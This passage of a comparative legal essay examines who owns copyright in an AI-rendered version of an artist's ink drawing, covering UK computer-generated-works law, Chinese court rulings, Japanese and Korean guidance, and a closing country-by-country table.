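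The same question could arise over *Suryast*, and accounts differ on who made the app. CIPPIC names Raghav Gupta as its creator, Chawla writes that Sahni commissioned it, and Music Publishers Canada says Sahni developed it.

In the United Kingdom, under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years.

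An English judge applied this rule to on-screen images in *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a dispute over pool video games. Each frame depended partly on how the player aimed the cue, but the judge held that the game's designer was the author because the player had contributed nothing artistic. An artist who uploads her own drawing has a better argument for authorship than that player, because the drawing is an artistic contribution.

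Section 9(3) covers only works with no human author. If our artist's contours make her a human author of the portrait, the section might not apply, and she could lose the chance to claim the skin and light. Someone who typed a three-word prompt would then get more protection for the model's work than she would. A court could avoid this by applying the section separately to the parts that no human made, but the statute refers to the work as a whole.

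The Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023) that originality in British copyright still requires an author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a picture without a human author could meet that test. In a consultation opened in December 2024, the British government proposed to repeal the special protection unless respondents could show that it had some benefit.

### Intellectual input and proof in China

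Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to treat the user of an image model as an author. In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), the claimant had used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture of a young woman and posted it online. According to CMS's *Li v Liu, 27 November 2023*, the defendant used the picture to illustrate an article on another platform and cropped out the claimant's watermark.

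The court held that the picture was an original work and that Li was its author. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters, and changed some of them after seeing the first results. The court regarded these decisions as intellectual investment that expressed Li's aesthetic judgment, and treated the software as a tool. Chawla observes that Sahni made a similar argument to the U.S. Copyright Office and lost.

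The court's reasoning is strongest where Li changed the prompts to correct something in the picture, and weaker where Li changed the random seed, which the U.S. Copyright Office would call re-rolling the dice. The decision is promising for an artist with a starting image, because a drawing shows far more personal expression than a list of prompts. A Chinese court that accepted her as author might also give her copyright in the whole picture, including the model's light and shading, rather than only in her lines.

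A second Chinese court reached a similar result for an image that a person had edited. SCL's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) describes a dispute in Changshu over an image of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. The claimant, Lin, generated it with Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop. The facts resemble Jason Allen's, but the Changshu court protected the image, whereas the US Copyright Office insisted on a disclaimer.

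Later decisions have made such claims harder to prove. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) covers a case about an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. The court said that claimants must explain and give evidence of their creative thinking, their commands to the model, and how they selected and modified the results. The claimant lost for lack of such evidence. A court in Zhangjiagang also refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not show enough creative work behind them.

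These decisions make Chinese law less generous in practice than *Li v. Liu* might suggest. A user who kept no records may get no more protection than she would in Munich. Someone who starts with a drawing has an advantage, because a dated sketch is good evidence of what she had decided before she used the model.

A Shanghai court has also held that copyright did not protect a claimant's prompts, according to National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). The claimant had written six sets for Midjourney, asking for subjects such as jellyfish, mushrooms and koi in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. The ruling is consistent with *Li v. Liu*, because a picture can be original even if the instructions for it are not. It means that a competitor could reuse our artist's prompt with his own drawing, though he could not reuse her drawing with a new prompt.

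### Government guidance in Japan and South Korea

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* in May 2024. The document does not bind courts, but it sets out how the agency would decide whether a user made a creative contribution:

- **Instructions.** Detailed instructions about the expression itself make authorship more likely. Long instructions that contain only ideas do not.
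- **Attempts.** The number of attempts does not matter by itself. It can help if the user looks at each result and revises her instructions in response.
- **Selection.** Choosing one output from several is not enough on its own.

Anything creative that a person adds to the output afterward has copyright in the usual way.

The second point is more favourable to users than the American approach because it gives some weight to repeated correction. Under this test, the number of prompts Allen wrote (624) would not help him, but the prompts might count if he could show how each one responded to the previous picture. The prompt "Photorealistic portrait, soft window light" would probably fail the first point.

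The Japanese guidance also mentions image-to-image generation, but only where the starting image belongs to someone else. In Japan, infringement requires similarity to the earlier work and reliance on it. The agency treats a user who feeds an existing picture into the model as having known of and relied on that picture. A photographer in the Düsseldorf claimant's position could therefore prove reliance easily, but she would still have to show that the output contained her creative expression.

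Uploading the starting image can itself infringe copyright. Japanese law allows people to copy works for data analysis if they do not intend to enjoy the expression in them, but the agency says this exception does not cover a user who uploads a picture to generate something similar. Someone who makes a comic version of another person's photograph may therefore infringe twice, first by uploading it and then by generating a picture that keeps its composition.

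South Korea's 2023 guide, from its culture ministry and copyright commission, is closer to the American approach. A person cannot register an output if she contributed nothing creative to it, but she can register her own additions or a creative selection and arrangement of generated material. On that basis, the commission registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film made from AI-generated material, as a compilation, much as the American office treated *Zarya of the Dawn*. Under guidance issued in 2025, registration also depends on the human contribution.

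Under that approach, Korea should recognize our artist's copyright in any part of her drawing that remains in the output, because she made the drawing before using the model. Her request for soft light is unlikely to count as a creative contribution to the rendering.

### The ink drawing in seven legal systems

The table covers the contours our artist drew and the skin and light the model added. It leaves out the eyes because she painted them herself, so each country should apply its ordinary originality test to them. "Inference" means the answer extends a rule or ruling beyond the facts it addressed.

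| Country | Main test | Drawn contours that remain recognizable | Skin and window light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, and probably other EU states | Author's own intellectual creation | Hers (inference from the Düsseldorf decision) | Nobody's (inference from the Munich decision on prompts) |
| Canada | Skill and judgment | Probably hers (inference; the *Suryast* case may settle it) | Probably nobody's (inference) |
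| India | Originality; author is the person who causes the work to be created | Hers (inference) | Possibly hers (inference from the Thaler ruling) |
| United Kingdom | Own intellectual creation, with a special rule for computer-generated works | Hers (inference) | Possibly hers for 50 years, while section 9(3) remains in force (inference) |
| China | Intellectual investment and personal expression, with evidence | Hers (inference) | Possibly hers if she has good records (inference from *Li v. Liu*) |
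| Japan | Creative contribution, judged case by case | Hers (inference) | Probably nobody's, because her prompt was short and general (inference from the 2024 guidance) |
| South Korea | Human creative contribution | Probably hers (inference) | Probably nobody's (inference from the 2023 guide) |
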